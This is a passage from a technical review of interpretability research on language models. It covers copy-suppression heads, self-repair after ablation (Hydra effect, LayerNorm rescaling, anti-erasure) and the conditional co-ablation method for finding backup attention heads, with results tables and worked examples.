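| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
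| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", ending in a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question increased true answers about as much as strengthening the heads did, though the comparison is rough because the question prompts were filtered separately. The 94.0 percent figure also makes the model look better than it did overall, because it excludes more than 1,300 of the 4,329 question prompts, on which the model gave neither word. With those included, it gave the true answer 64 percent of the time.

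Much of the false word's advantage therefore comes from repeating a sentence almost word for word, a pattern that induction heads continue. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* found the same effect with statements. When the false statement began with "Consider" and the subject's name, then continued with "It", while the second sentence kept its usual form, the unaltered model gave 2,186 true answers instead of 412. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, it gave only 45. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 increased the number of true answers for every combination of sentences, but the best result ranged from 3,297 to 7,651.

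The result also depends on the prompt's topic. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted GPT-2 small's original prompts by topic. After they strengthened the heads, the model gave the true word more often than the false one in only three topics: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. The first two make up more than half of the prompts, and nearly all of those are about which company makes a product, usually one whose name begins with the company's name. In the other topics, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood.

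In Pythia-6.9B, even the direction of a head's effect can depend on the topic. Head L24H5 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it.

The approach worked much less well on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that strongly favoured the false word, but support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true word by 5, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The choice between the two words may depend less on particular heads in this model, or the logit lens may have failed to find the right ones. About half of the final logits for both words appeared only in the last layer, which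 the researchers couldn't explain. All the models in their study were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

### Several retrieved passages

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents often gives the model several passages at once. These passages can contradict one another, and any of them can be wrong. A search found no experiments on copy-suppression heads in this setting.

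The closest work deals with heads that copy. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a test in which researchers hide an answer among irrelevant passages and look for the heads that copy it into the output, called retrieval heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses the attention of these heads to choose which parts of the context are available to the model as it generates text. Attention alone wouldn't distinguish a suppressor from a retrieval head, though, because both could attend to the same passage.

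## Self-repair in factual recall and in ordinary text

Wang and colleagues studied only GPT-2 small, on one templated task. When they deleted its name movers, the model kept most of its preference for Mary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar recovery when they deleted whole attention layers from a much larger model that was recalling facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found recovery when they deleted single heads in several models on ordinary text. The amount varied so much from one token to the next that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it.

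### Deleting a layer while the model recalls a fact

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from CounterFact, the dataset Ortu and colleagues later used, but these prompts contained no false statements. In a prompt like "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", the model has to recall "baseball".

They used direct logit attribution to measure each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, and resample ablation to measure its total effect. They averaged over 15 replacement prompts because results from single prompts were noisy. They also centred the logits by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, so that an equal shift in all the logits didn't count.

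On most prompts, and for most layers, the total effect of deleting a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because deleting a layer removes what it wrote to the logits and may also break later components that rely on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were barely correlated.

To see where the difference came from, the team deleted one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their main example, deleting attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the top token's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They acknowledge that the name isn't quite accurate, because sometimes only one later layer compensates, and the deletion still does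 some damage on average.

The late MLPs helped in a different way, by lowering the top token's logit less after the deletion. In the intact model, many of them lower this logit, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that they erase part of what earlier layers wrote. L10H7 changes similarly when the name movers are gone, but the MLPs aren't doing copy suppression, since "Baseball" doesn't appear in the prompt and an MLP can't attend to earlier words.

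The following invented numbers show how the two changes combine. Each entry is a contribution to the logit of "baseball".

| | Intact model | After deleting the attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted attention layer | 4 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 1 | 2.2 |
| Late MLPs | −2 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 3 | 1.8 |

The direct effect is 4, but the logit falls by only 1.2. The later attention layer offsets 1.2 of the direct effect and the MLPs offset 1.6, or 70 percent in total. McGrath and colleagues found about the same percentage in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

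Deleting an attention layer can therefore be harmless for two different reasons. A later attention layer may fully replace the deleted layer's contribution, or the MLPs may have been erasing that contribution all along, so that the model never benefited from it. McGrath and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that the total effect is zero in both cases.

They repeated the measurement for every layer on all the prompts and summed the resulting changes in the direct effects of later layers. Early attention layers had almost no direct effect to restore, though deleting them did a lot of damage indirectly. Very late layers had few components after them that could compensate. For the layers in between, compensation rose roughly in proportion to the direct effect the model had lost. At layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation between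 prompts. Past layer 13, compensation was always smaller than the loss.

The balance between the two kinds of compensation also changed with depth. Later attention layers contributed more of it after early deletions, but by layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLPs erasing less. Self-repair includes both layers taking over and layers erasing less, so the 70 percent figure doesn't measure the model's spare capacity.

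Deleting a whole layer doesn't show which heads in the later layers respond, or whether the same ones respond on every prompt. The experiment also measures only one token's logit. If the later layers raised "football" as much as "baseball", the logit of "baseball" would recover but its margin over "football" wouldn't.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda deleted one attention head at a time. They used models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families as well as Llama-7B, and tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the collection of text that its developers had trained it on. Instead of the model's top token, they followed the logit of the token that actually came next. They defined self-repair as the part of the change in this logit that the head's own lost contribution doesn't account for:

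self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The replacement output came from unrelated text and its direct effect averaged close to zero, so deleting a head usually changed its direct effect by about minus the original value.

The result can also be negative. If the logit falls by 0.8 when the head supplied only 0.5, then the contribution from later components has fallen by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda regard this as breakage and didn't study it further.

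Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly reflect tokens where the head had little direct effect. For each head, the researchers therefore kept the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was highest, or about 20,000 out of a million. The averages describe what happens when a head is unusually useful, not what happens across ordinary text as a whole.

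Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so deleting a head still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect. The amount of repair could vary a lot between heads in the same layer, and no simple rule such as "later components restore 70 percent" fitted the results.

Self-repair varied even more between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. L22H11 and L20H6 showed clear self-repair on average, but on some tokens there was almost none, and on others the compensation exceeded the original loss, so deleting a helpful head improved the prediction. For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, a larger direct effect didn't reliably mean a larger drop after deletion. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same weak relationship with whole layers.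 Rushing and Nanda had suspected this was because deleting a whole layer was too drastic, but the relationship was just as weak for some single heads.

### Repair by rescaling

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. This is surprising because Pythia's attention heads and MLPs run in parallel within each layer, so no head or MLP receives the output of a last-layer head. Only the final LayerNorm comes between that head and the unembedding matrix.

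LayerNorm centres the residual stream and divides it by a number proportional to its length. If a deletion makes the vector shorter, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains has a larger effect.

For example, suppose the final residual stream is the two-number vector (6, 8), which has length 10. Let the right token's logit be ten times the second number divided by the length, so the logit is 8. One head contributed 2 of the 8 in the second number.

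1. Delete the head, and the vector becomes (6, 6).
2. If the divisor stays frozen at 10, the logit falls to 10 × 6 / 10 = 6. The head's direct effect is therefore 2.
3. If LayerNorm recalculates the length, the new divisor is about 8.5, and the logit is 10 × 6 / 8.5, or about 7.1.

Rescaling has offset 1.1 of the 2 lost, although no head or neuron changed what it wrote. With S as the old divisor and S′ as the new one, Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head whose output goes straight to the final LayerNorm:

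change in logit = (S / S′ − 1) × old logit + (S / S′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the boost to the old logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution, slightly enlarged. The boost usually exceeds the enlargement because the logit of a well-predicted token is much larger than any single head's contribution to it. Even a small change in length can matter. If S / S′ is 1.02, the old logit is 10 and the head supplied 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling alone offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss.

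Deleting a head can lengthen the vector instead of shortening it, if the head's output opposes the rest of the residual stream and so makes the vector shorter. Shortening is more likely on the tokens where a head most strongly supports the right answer, because other components tend to support the same answer there and their outputs point in similar directions. Restricting the analysis to the top 2 percent of tokens therefore exaggerates the effect.

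When the output of L11H2 in Pythia-160M was replaced with its output on other text, the divisor shrank on 90.66 percent of the selected tokens. It shrank on 98.75 percent with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. They describe this as an indication of direction more than a precise figure. Their caution is justified because they calculated a percentage for each token and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 100 to 100 before averaging. If LayerNorm increased the lost effect by 80 percent on one token and offset 60 percent of it on another, the true average would be −10 percent, but the clipped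 average would be 30 percent. The clipped average would also be 30 percent if LayerNorm offset more than the whole lost effect on 30 percent of tokens and none of it on the rest.

The paper's summary also describes the 30 percent as a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the head's direct effect. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1 and self-repair restores 0.6, with 0.3 of that coming from LayerNorm, then LayerNorm restores 30 percent of the direct effect but provides half of the self-repair.

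*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that rescaling is too large to ignore in GPT-2 small. Baroni and colleagues calculated each head's contribution to the right token once with LayerNorm's final divisor frozen and once with it recalculated. On average, the two values differed by 49 percent of the average direct effect. This isn't an estimate of self-repair, because it counts differences in both directions. They also subtracted each head's output entirely, the kind of deletion that changes the length most.

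Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, and the gap disappeared, as it must without LayerNorm's rescaling. These models predict text nearly as well as the originals. Repeating the deletion experiments on them would show how much repair other components do without LayerNorm, but they didn't do this.

Rescaling explains much less about how a model chooses between two names. It multiplies the margin between them by the same factor as everything else, so a factor of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average margin of 3.56. Ignoring a fixed bias in the final layer, it also can't change which name scores higher. Gong and colleagues froze the scaling in GPT-2 small and found that the backup name movers stood out more clearly, so rescaling doesn't create them.

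### Neurons that stop opposing

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda found, which they call anti-erasure, is a finer-grained version of McGrath and colleagues' erasing MLPs. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If the head is deleted, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1, and the difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair.

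They looked for such neurons by deleting L10H11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They took the 2 percent of tokens on which that layer compensated most, and on each one they picked out the neuron whose contribution had risen furthest. Most of these neurons had been lowering the right token's logit, and lowered it less once the head was gone. The layer as a whole almost always raised the right token, so a layer that is helpful overall can still contain neurons that erase. (Choosing the neurons that rose furthest favours ones that started low, so this selection probably makes the pattern look somewhat cleaner than it is.)

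The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When the researchers deleted head L30H8, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect on more than 40 percent of the selected tokens. Repair was similarly concentrated in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. The researchers also observed informally that a few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's net repair. They chose not to publish one overall share for anti-erasure because small changes to the experiment could change it a lot.

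Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of the layer's neurons hardly changed, while the other 40 percent changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out. A few neurons can therefore appear to supply more than 100 percent of the repair, while many others reduce the total. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically lowered the right token's score before the deletion, so the others must have compensated in some other way.

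The neurons that contribute most to self-repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, even the neuron that appeared most often among the top ten contributors was there for only 16 percent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of words, which would explain why the same neurons often reappear within a prompt but not across prompts.

### Why a model would have this capacity

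Nobody deletes a model's heads during normal use, so training gives the model no obvious reason to prepare for deletion. McGrath and colleagues point out that a capacity used only after deletion would waste parameters.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes self-repair, but DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, and it still compensated for deletions. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the idea. The result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

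They conjecture that training sometimes damages parts of the network by accident. An update that improves one thing may break another, and a model with some redundancy would lose less while it recovers. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that they haven't tested it. They also mention superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, as a possible cause of self-repair.

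*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that training can increase self-repair. As researchers fine-tuned a model on the names task, self-repair of the name mover L9H9 grew steadily until it changed suddenly. But they measured self-repair in logits, using Rushing and Nanda's formula. Deleting a head that contributes more leaves more to repair, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that the model was getting better at repairing.

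Rushing and Nanda suggest that part of self-repair may be accidental. An ablation can put a model into a state that no real text would produce, and the model's response may be a side effect of how it is built. LayerNorm is the clearest example, since it always divides by the scale of its input and nobody designed it to compensate for deleted heads. They suspect that more cases will prove accidental, but they don't claim that all self-repair is.

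*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in an image model depended on what the deleted block had computed. Disturbances of equal size didn't have the same effect, so the compensation wasn't just a reaction to being disturbed. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) describes a less selective recovery in a language model. When researchers erased a direction inside the model, later layers rebuilt it, but they also returned to that direction after control edits of the same size. The paper leaves open how much known forms of self-repair contribute to this regrowth.

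Anti-erasure is easier to explain, because the opposition may be useful even when nothing has been deleted. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists of three answers, such as three cities in a country. Even after a model had named one city, its MLPs continued to raise that city's logit along with the others. From layer 28 on, attention lowered the logits of cities the model had already named, and the MLPs strengthened this suppression. Without some such suppression, the model would be likely to repeat itself. A component that suppresses strong candidates in normal use could look like a repair mechanism when an experimenter deletes whatever it was opposing.

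The same may be true much earlier in the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to partly oppose that of the layer just before it, mostly through its MLP. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent early in OLMo's training and appeared by about a fifth of the way through, so it is learned and doesn't come from the architecture alone.

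The team then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing it could make the next layer's output reverse direction and restore some of what was missing. Between these extremes, the response changed almost linearly, much as the compensation McGrath and colleagues found rose in proportion to what they had deleted.

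Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers output several candidate features and that the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might output features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the right one. They found that a layer cancels some parts of the previous layer's output almost completely and strengthens others. This fits their explanation, but they didn't test it directly. They also measured whole vectors, so their results don't show how much of any answer's logit the next layer restores.

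They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout might be why, since both include it. If dropout were the main source of compensation, one would expect the opposite. Because they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, correction between neighbouring layers also can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Backup heads need an explanation of their own, because they do more after a deletion instead of opposing less. Rushing and Nanda propose what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer takes the residual stream as a rough guess at the next token and tries to improve it. Suppose several heads can copy a name:

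1. An earlier component writes a signal that the prediction still needs a name.
2. The first capable head copies the name and writes a signal that the job is done.
3. Later heads that could have copied it detect this signal and do less.
4. If an experimenter deletes the first head, the need for a name remains and the "done" signal never arrives, so a later head copies the name instead.

In this explanation, several heads learn similar jobs because each is useful on some text, and self-repair happens because they avoid duplicating each other's work, so no head has to exist as a spare. This would also fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads respond mostly to something in the name movers' output other than the prediction, although nobody has identified it as a signal that the job is done.

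Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. On more varied text, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names while the model is intact. On the names task, the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names, so the information they needed was already in the stream before the name movers acted. But this change also removed everything the model had added to the stream after that point, so it doesn't show which part had kept the backups from copying.

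The researchers also added a head's own output back into its input. The more of its output they added back to L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, the less that head contributed to the right token. A head that responded to a "done" signal in its own output would behave this way. But other heads contributed more after the same change, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

The hypothesis doesn't cover every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to show self-repair, perhaps because their work is so basic that the model always relies on the same heads for it. The S-inhibition heads also fit the hypothesis poorly. They depend on a particular chain of earlier heads to detect the repeated name, and a later layer would need much of that chain to do the same job.

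## Finding backup heads by removing the main heads first

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers by deleting the three name movers and searching the damaged model again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general method called conditional co-ablation. They delete each head from the intact model and from a model without its main heads, then rank the heads by how much larger the effect is in the second model.

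They started by deleting heads on the names task, using a single sentence template and setting the deleted heads' outputs to zero. The intact model's margin for Mary over John was 2.57, and deleting the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29. The table compares the drop in margin from deleting several heads at once with the sum of the drops from deleting the same heads one at a time.

| Heads deleted | Separate drops added up | Drop when deleted together |
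|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Deleting only the main heads or only the backup heads does little damage, but deleting both does 1.9 times the damage expected from deleting each group separately. For random sets of heads of the same size, the actual and expected damage were about equal.

Gong and colleagues credit the backups with keeping the margin at 2.29, but by their own measurements, other heads compensated about as much. Before they were deleted, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin. After the deletion, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11. The other 133 heads went from lowering the margin by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, a gain of 1.17. Those 133 include the two negative heads, which suppress Mary less after the deletion.

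### Scoring each head twice

Let S be the set of main heads, u any other head, and z the model's full list of logits. The score compares two effects:

δ(u) = z(nothing deleted) − z(u deleted)

δ(u | S) = z(S deleted) − z(S and u deleted)

score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by each token's original probability and averaged over the prompts. If a deletion lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1, and "Mary" had a probability of 50 percent, the size is 0.25. If "Mary" had a probability of 1 percent, the size would be about 0.01. Lowering every logit by 1 gives a size of zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

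The researcher therefore doesn't have to specify the right answer, and the score counts changes to any likely token, not just to the two names. Less than 1 percent of each known backup's effect on the logits lies along the direction that separates Mary from John.

The score also ignores the direction of an effect, so a head can score highly by doing more to make Mary less likely. It is designed to find only one of the two kinds of self-repair on this task, backup heads that copy more, which should get positive scores. A negative head that has less to suppress also helps make Mary more likely again, but it should get a negative score because deleting it changes less after the main heads are removed.

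The growth in a head's effect has an exact interpretation in terms of interactions. The interaction between two heads is the effect of deleting both minus the effects of deleting each alone. With a single main head s, the definitions give:

δ(u | s) = δ(u and s) − δ(s) = δ(u) + interaction(u, s)

So the change in u's effect is its interaction with s. With three main heads, u has seven possible interactions: one with each head, one with each pair and one with all three at once. Gong and colleagues prove that δ(u | S) − δ(u) is always the sum of these interactions. The method measures only this sum, so it can't show which main head a backup covers for, and interactions with opposite signs may cancel.

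Measuring only the total takes much less computation. For the 141 candidate heads in the names task, the method needs 283 evaluations of the model on top of the intact run, compared with 567 to measure just the interactions between pairs. On one graphics processor, the method took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, tested how much accounting for interactions between heads helps predict the effects of deletions on this task. Erramilli fitted predictions to 160 combinations of deleted name movers, backups and negative heads, then tested them on 320 new combinations. A prediction that added up the heads' separate effects missed the average change in margin by 0.486. Allowing for interactions between the three groups reduced the error to 0.395. Allowing only for the interaction between name movers and negative heads worked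 just as well, so the backups' interactions added nothing measurable here. Erramilli cautions that this doesn't single out one pair of groups as the explanation.

### Why a backup can be invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove that some common measurements on an intact model can miss a backup completely. They construct a model with the following output:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

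Here w is a push towards the right answer, and q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The backup's activity, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the backup is deleted. The model also contains an irrelevant head, n, which is just as active as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula.

1. In the intact model, q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Deleting either b or n changes nothing, and neither does a slight change in their activity.
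2. Without the main heads, q is 0 and the bracket equals b, which is 1. The backup now supplies the whole push, and the logits are the same as before.
3. Deleting the backup as well removes the push, while deleting n still changes nothing.

In the intact model, the two heads have the same activity, the same deletion effect and the same gradient (the response of the logits to a slight change in activity). Any score calculated from these three quantities is therefore the same for both. Conditional co-ablation distinguishes them because only the backup head's deletion effect grows once the main heads are removed.

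The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that GPT-2 small is one. It also leaves out other things a researcher could measure without deleting anything, such as where a head attends. The known backups in GPT-2 small aren't fully dormant, since together they directly supply 0.57 of the intact margin.

### Recovering the eight known backups

To test the method, the researchers gave it the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups among the other heads. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

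| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Deletion effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Deletion effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in deletion effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Attention to Mary in the intact model | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution to the margin | 0.971 |
| Deletion effect after removal divided by effect before | 0.984 |

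Comparing the intact and damaged models matters more than how the effect is measured. The best gradient-based score rises from 0.665 to 0.938 when its value in the intact model is subtracted from its value in the damaged one.

Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still place many non-backup heads near the top. The method's top eight heads include four of the known backups, and its top 20 include six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them puts all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because division becomes unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero, and because their result about interactions applies to the difference.

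The high score for ranking heads by attention weakens the practical case for deleting heads here. The known backups place 19 percent of their attention on Mary on average, compared with 3 percent for other heads, so this ranking finds them in the intact model. Even ranking heads by the correlation between their output strength and that of the name movers scores 0.93. But the attention ranking requires knowing what kind of head to look for, which may not be possible on a less familiar task.

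The ranking by direct contribution requires the researcher to know the right and wrong names. It also has an advantage in this test, because Wang and colleagues used almost the same measurement to identify the backups. But its top eight repeatedly includes the negative head L10H7.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by deleting the name movers, so a method that also deletes the name movers might be expected to find the same heads. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list without deleting any heads. They took heads that attend to Mary and can copy names, and the three that contributed most to the margin were exactly the known name movers. They then picked out five weak contributors, three of them known backups and the other two L11H1 and L11H6. Conditional co-ablation recovered this list with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single deletions. The single-deletion score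 was bound to be low, though, because the researchers had chosen these heads for contributing little to the intact model.

They also checked that the method doesn't simply favour late layers, where all eight backups are. When they ranked only the heads in layers 9 to 11, the ROC-AUC was 0.909. It was 0.93 and 0.92 on two other sentence templates, and between 0.941 and 0.974 with four different ways of replacing a deleted head's output.

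### Removing the wrong heads

To test whether any large disturbance would make the backups more important, whichever heads it removed, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the model's output. When they used these as the main heads, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than chance. With the real name movers it stayed at about 0.94, so it matters which heads are missing.

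The method also depends on the researcher to supply the main heads. An incomplete list does no harm in this case, since a single name mover is enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads lowers the score, which fell to 0.92 when Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers and to 0.74 when they added four. On a new task, a researcher would first have to find the main heads by another method, and Gong and colleagues didn't test how well the two steps work together.

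The LayerNorm rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described could also have produced false backups. When Gong and colleagues held all LayerNorm divisors at their original values, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. The known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, while the average growth of other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore been making unrelated heads look more like backups.

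### Keeping the backups from reacting

A head can get a high score without changing what it writes, if its output simply matters more once the name movers are gone. To find out whether a head's reaction helps the model recover, the researchers froze it:

1. Run the intact model and record the outputs of eight chosen heads at the last token.
2. Delete the name movers and let the rest of the model react.
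3. Delete the name movers again, but hold the eight heads at their recorded outputs.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 2.

The difference is what the heads' reaction was worth. The table gives it for several ways of choosing the eight heads.

| Eight heads frozen | Known backups among them | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| The known backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
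| Random heads | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |
| Largest deletion effects after removing the name movers | 1 | 0.03 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
| Output strength most closely tied to the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 |

The known backups help the model recover by reacting. All of their 0.57 must come from the six heads in layers 10 and 11, because L9H0 and L9H7 come too early to react. The figure for random heads is much less certain than the others, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four sets of prompts.

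The set whose freezing lowered the margin by 1.36 contained no known backups, so a large drop isn't enough to identify a backup. Released suppression could explain such cases. If the frozen set includes L10H7, that head keeps lowering the score for "Mary" as strongly as if the name movers were still copying the name, and the margin falls. The ranking by direct contribution, which often selects L10H7, picked eight heads whose freezing lowered the margin by 1.62. Gong and colleagues don't treat the size of the drop as a measure of how well a set matches the backups.

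They also deleted the name movers partially, reducing their output a quarter at a time. The average damage from deleting one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. This is an almost even increase from the first reduction, with no sudden jump.

### Adding the heads to the circuit

Gong and colleagues also tested the circuit for completeness, using only one deletion, the removal of the name movers:

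gap = | drop in the model's margin − drop in the circuit's margin |

The circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. The circuit with the known backups had a gap of 0.30, so the heads from conditional co-ablation did slightly better than the known backups the method was meant to find.

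Ranking heads by the effect of deleting them after the name movers were gone was simpler and worked even better. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap to 0.18. Only one of those heads is a known backup, and freezing them had barely hurt performance. A set of heads can evidently give the circuit the right overall response even if the model doesn't use them to recover.

The researchers therefore ran a stricter test, in which they deleted the name movers together with each set of eight heads and compared the result with deleting the name movers and the known backups. The margin differed by 0.99 on average with the heads from conditional co-ablation, by 1.71 with those from the simpler ranking, and by 1.24 with random heads.

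Gong and colleagues call 0.99 a close match, which is generous given that deleting the name movers and known backups lowers the margin by only 1.30. The match is better across the model's whole prediction, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the result with the known backups was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

### Tests without known backups

No other model or task has a comparable list of known backups, so the researchers tested the method more widely by measuring repair directly. They deleted a group of main heads and then froze one other head at a time. They did this for the name movers and the S-inhibition heads on the names task, and for induction heads and duplicate token heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. They ran three versions of the test for each group.

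They then ranked the heads by score and by measured repair, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average was only 0.123. Even for the name movers it was 0.204, so the score is a poor guide to how much repair a given head does. This may be partly because suppressors that help by suppressing less count towards repair but get low scores.

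The researchers also tried eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using repeated random tokens instead of names. In each model, they deleted the four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The table shows this drop divided by the drop with ten random heads, so a value above 1 means the deletion did more damage than a random choice.

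| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single deletions | Best gradient-based score | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
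| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random heads in all eight models and the next ten induction heads in five. But it had no clear advantage over scores from the intact model. It averaged 6.70 across model families, compared with 6.86 for the best gradient-based score.

The test also can't show that the ten heads are backups. Deleting heads that were important all along would cause a large drop too, and Gong and colleagues had already rejected damage as a way to identify backups on the names task. Induction heads may be a poor choice for looking for backups, given Rushing and Nanda's informal impression that they don't show self-repair. The method's ability to find backup name movers in a larger model is still untested.

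Some behaviours may have no small set of backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that distinguish animate from inanimate things. After finding a circuit in each of four models, the researchers removed its connections and ran the same search on what was left. They found almost nothing that could do the job in any model. A backup could still have escaped the search if it was spread over many more connections or appeared only on other kinds of text.

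## What deletion experiments can and cannot show about how an entity was chosen

Suppressors and backups both change what they write when an experimenter deletes a copying head, so two sound experiments on the same head can give very different numbers. An invented circuit makes the differences easy to calculate. Three heads affect Mary's margin over John:

- The copier adds 3.0.
- The suppressor subtracts a third of whatever the copier adds, which is 1.0 here.
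- The backup adds 0.2 while the copier works and 1.2 when the copier is gone.

The intact margin is 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2. The table gives each experiment's result and the question it answers.

| Experiment | Margin afterwards | Drop | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the copier | 1.2 | 1.0 | What does the model lose without the copier, once the other heads have reacted? |
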